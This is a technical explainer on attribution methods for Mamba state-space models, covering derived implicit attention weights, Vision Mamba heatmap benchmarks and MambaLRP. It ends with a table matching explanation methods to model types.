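Mamba is a state-space model. It reads tokens in order and carries information forward in a state of fixed size, without computing attention. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that one can still derive a table of weights between tokens. For one channel (one component of the token vectors), the layer computes

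$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. Ā_t controls how much of the old state remains, B̄_t how much of the new token enters, and C_t what the layer reads out. All three depend on the input. Substituting each state into the next gives the weight of token j in the output for token i:

$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i\,\bar A_i\,\bar A_{i-1}\cdots \bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j$$

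Suppose the state is a single number, with Ā₂ = 0.5, Ā₃ = 0.9 and C₃ = 2. The output at the third token then has these weights:

| | B̄ | Calculation | Implicit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.90 |
| Token 2 | −0.4 | 2 × 0.9 × (−0.4) | −0.72 |
| Token 3 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 | 1.00 |

With all inputs equal to 1, the weights add up to 1.18, which matches the step-by-step output. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. They also depend on the tokens in between. If Ā₃ were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the third token would erase most of the state, and the weight of Token 1 would fall to 0.10.

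Each channel has its own table of attention weights. The smallest Vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a ViT of similar size has three heads, so a heatmap has to average over far more tables. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf averaged them and combined the layers as in rollout. For a class-specific version, they multiplied the averaged weights by the gradient of the class score with respect to the block's output and kept the positive part. The results table shows how both versions performed for Vision Mamba-small on ImageNet.

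| Map | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit weights averaged over layers | 17.3 | 34.0 | 45.1 |
| Rollout of implicit weights | 18.8 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Class-specific version | 16.6 | 39.6 | 54.2 |

The class-specific map is best on two measures, but rollout is better at identifying patches that don't matter. In maps averaged over the test set, patches close to the [CLS] token had more influence. Vision Mamba puts this token in the middle or at the end of the sequence, so a region may be bright partly because it is near that token.

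The implicit weights also cover only one step of a Mamba block. The block applies a short convolution before that step and multiplies the step's output by a gate computed from the same input, so a large weight can contribute little, as in gated attention. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds the gate, the convolution and normalization to the derived map, and extends the approach to other recurrent models.

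The gate poses the same problem for relevance propagation as attention does, because both factors of the product depend on the input. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) explain that MambaLRP avoids this by treating the gate as a constant and sending all the relevance through the other factor, as CP-LRP does with attention weights. The heatmap therefore can't show why a gate opened. Stefani and colleagues also compared MambaLRP's heatmaps with recordings of where people looked, which tests only how plausible the heatmaps are. The heatmaps matched human gaze well on medical images, but their intensities had almost no linear correlation with it on natural images.

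### Matching the method to the model and the question

Speed also limits the choice. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM took an average of 0.027 seconds per picture, RISE took 0.67 seconds, and occlusion, which covers one region at a time, took 11 seconds. A practical approach is to use a fast method for every picture and check a sample with a slower one that changes the input. But RISE isn't a reliable reference everywhere. On the product photographs, it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models with a final feature grid.

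The table lists reasonable starting points. Each still needs the faithfulness checks on the model in question.

| Model | Question | Methods to try | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Which region supported this class? | Grad-CAM; SmoothGrad for finer detail | Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse for small images or thin shapes |
| ViT with [CLS] | Which patches supported this class? | AttnLRP with the γ-rule; LeGrad; Grad-CAM on the tokens entering the last attention step | Grad-CAM is blank on the last block's output; background patches can hold information about the whole image |
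| ViT with [CLS] | How could information have reached [CLS]? | Attention rollout | Same map for every class; often nearly flat; ignores value vectors |
| Swin, PVT or another model with a final feature grid | Which region supported this class? | Grad-CAM on the final grid | Blocky maps; no standard rollout or AttnLRP; VarGrad is unstable on Swin |
| EfficientViT | Which region supported this class? | SmoothGrad or VarGrad, checked by covering regions | Grad-CAM on the final grid can miss the object |
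| Vision Mamba | Which patches supported this class? | MambaLRP; class-specific implicit attention | Implicit weights may omit the gate; patches near [CLS] can dominate |
| Text generator | Which parts of the prompt affected this answer? | AttnLRP for tokens; AtMan or AT2 for sentences and passages | Removing one passage misses repeated evidence; rollout favours the first token |
| Image-text model with cross-attention | Which patches and words affected this answer? | Chefer and colleagues' cross-attention rules | Gradients can miss inputs whose effect has levelled off |
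| Any Transformer | What does this head contribute? | Swapping the head's output between two inputs | Other heads can take over; testing many heads produces false positives |
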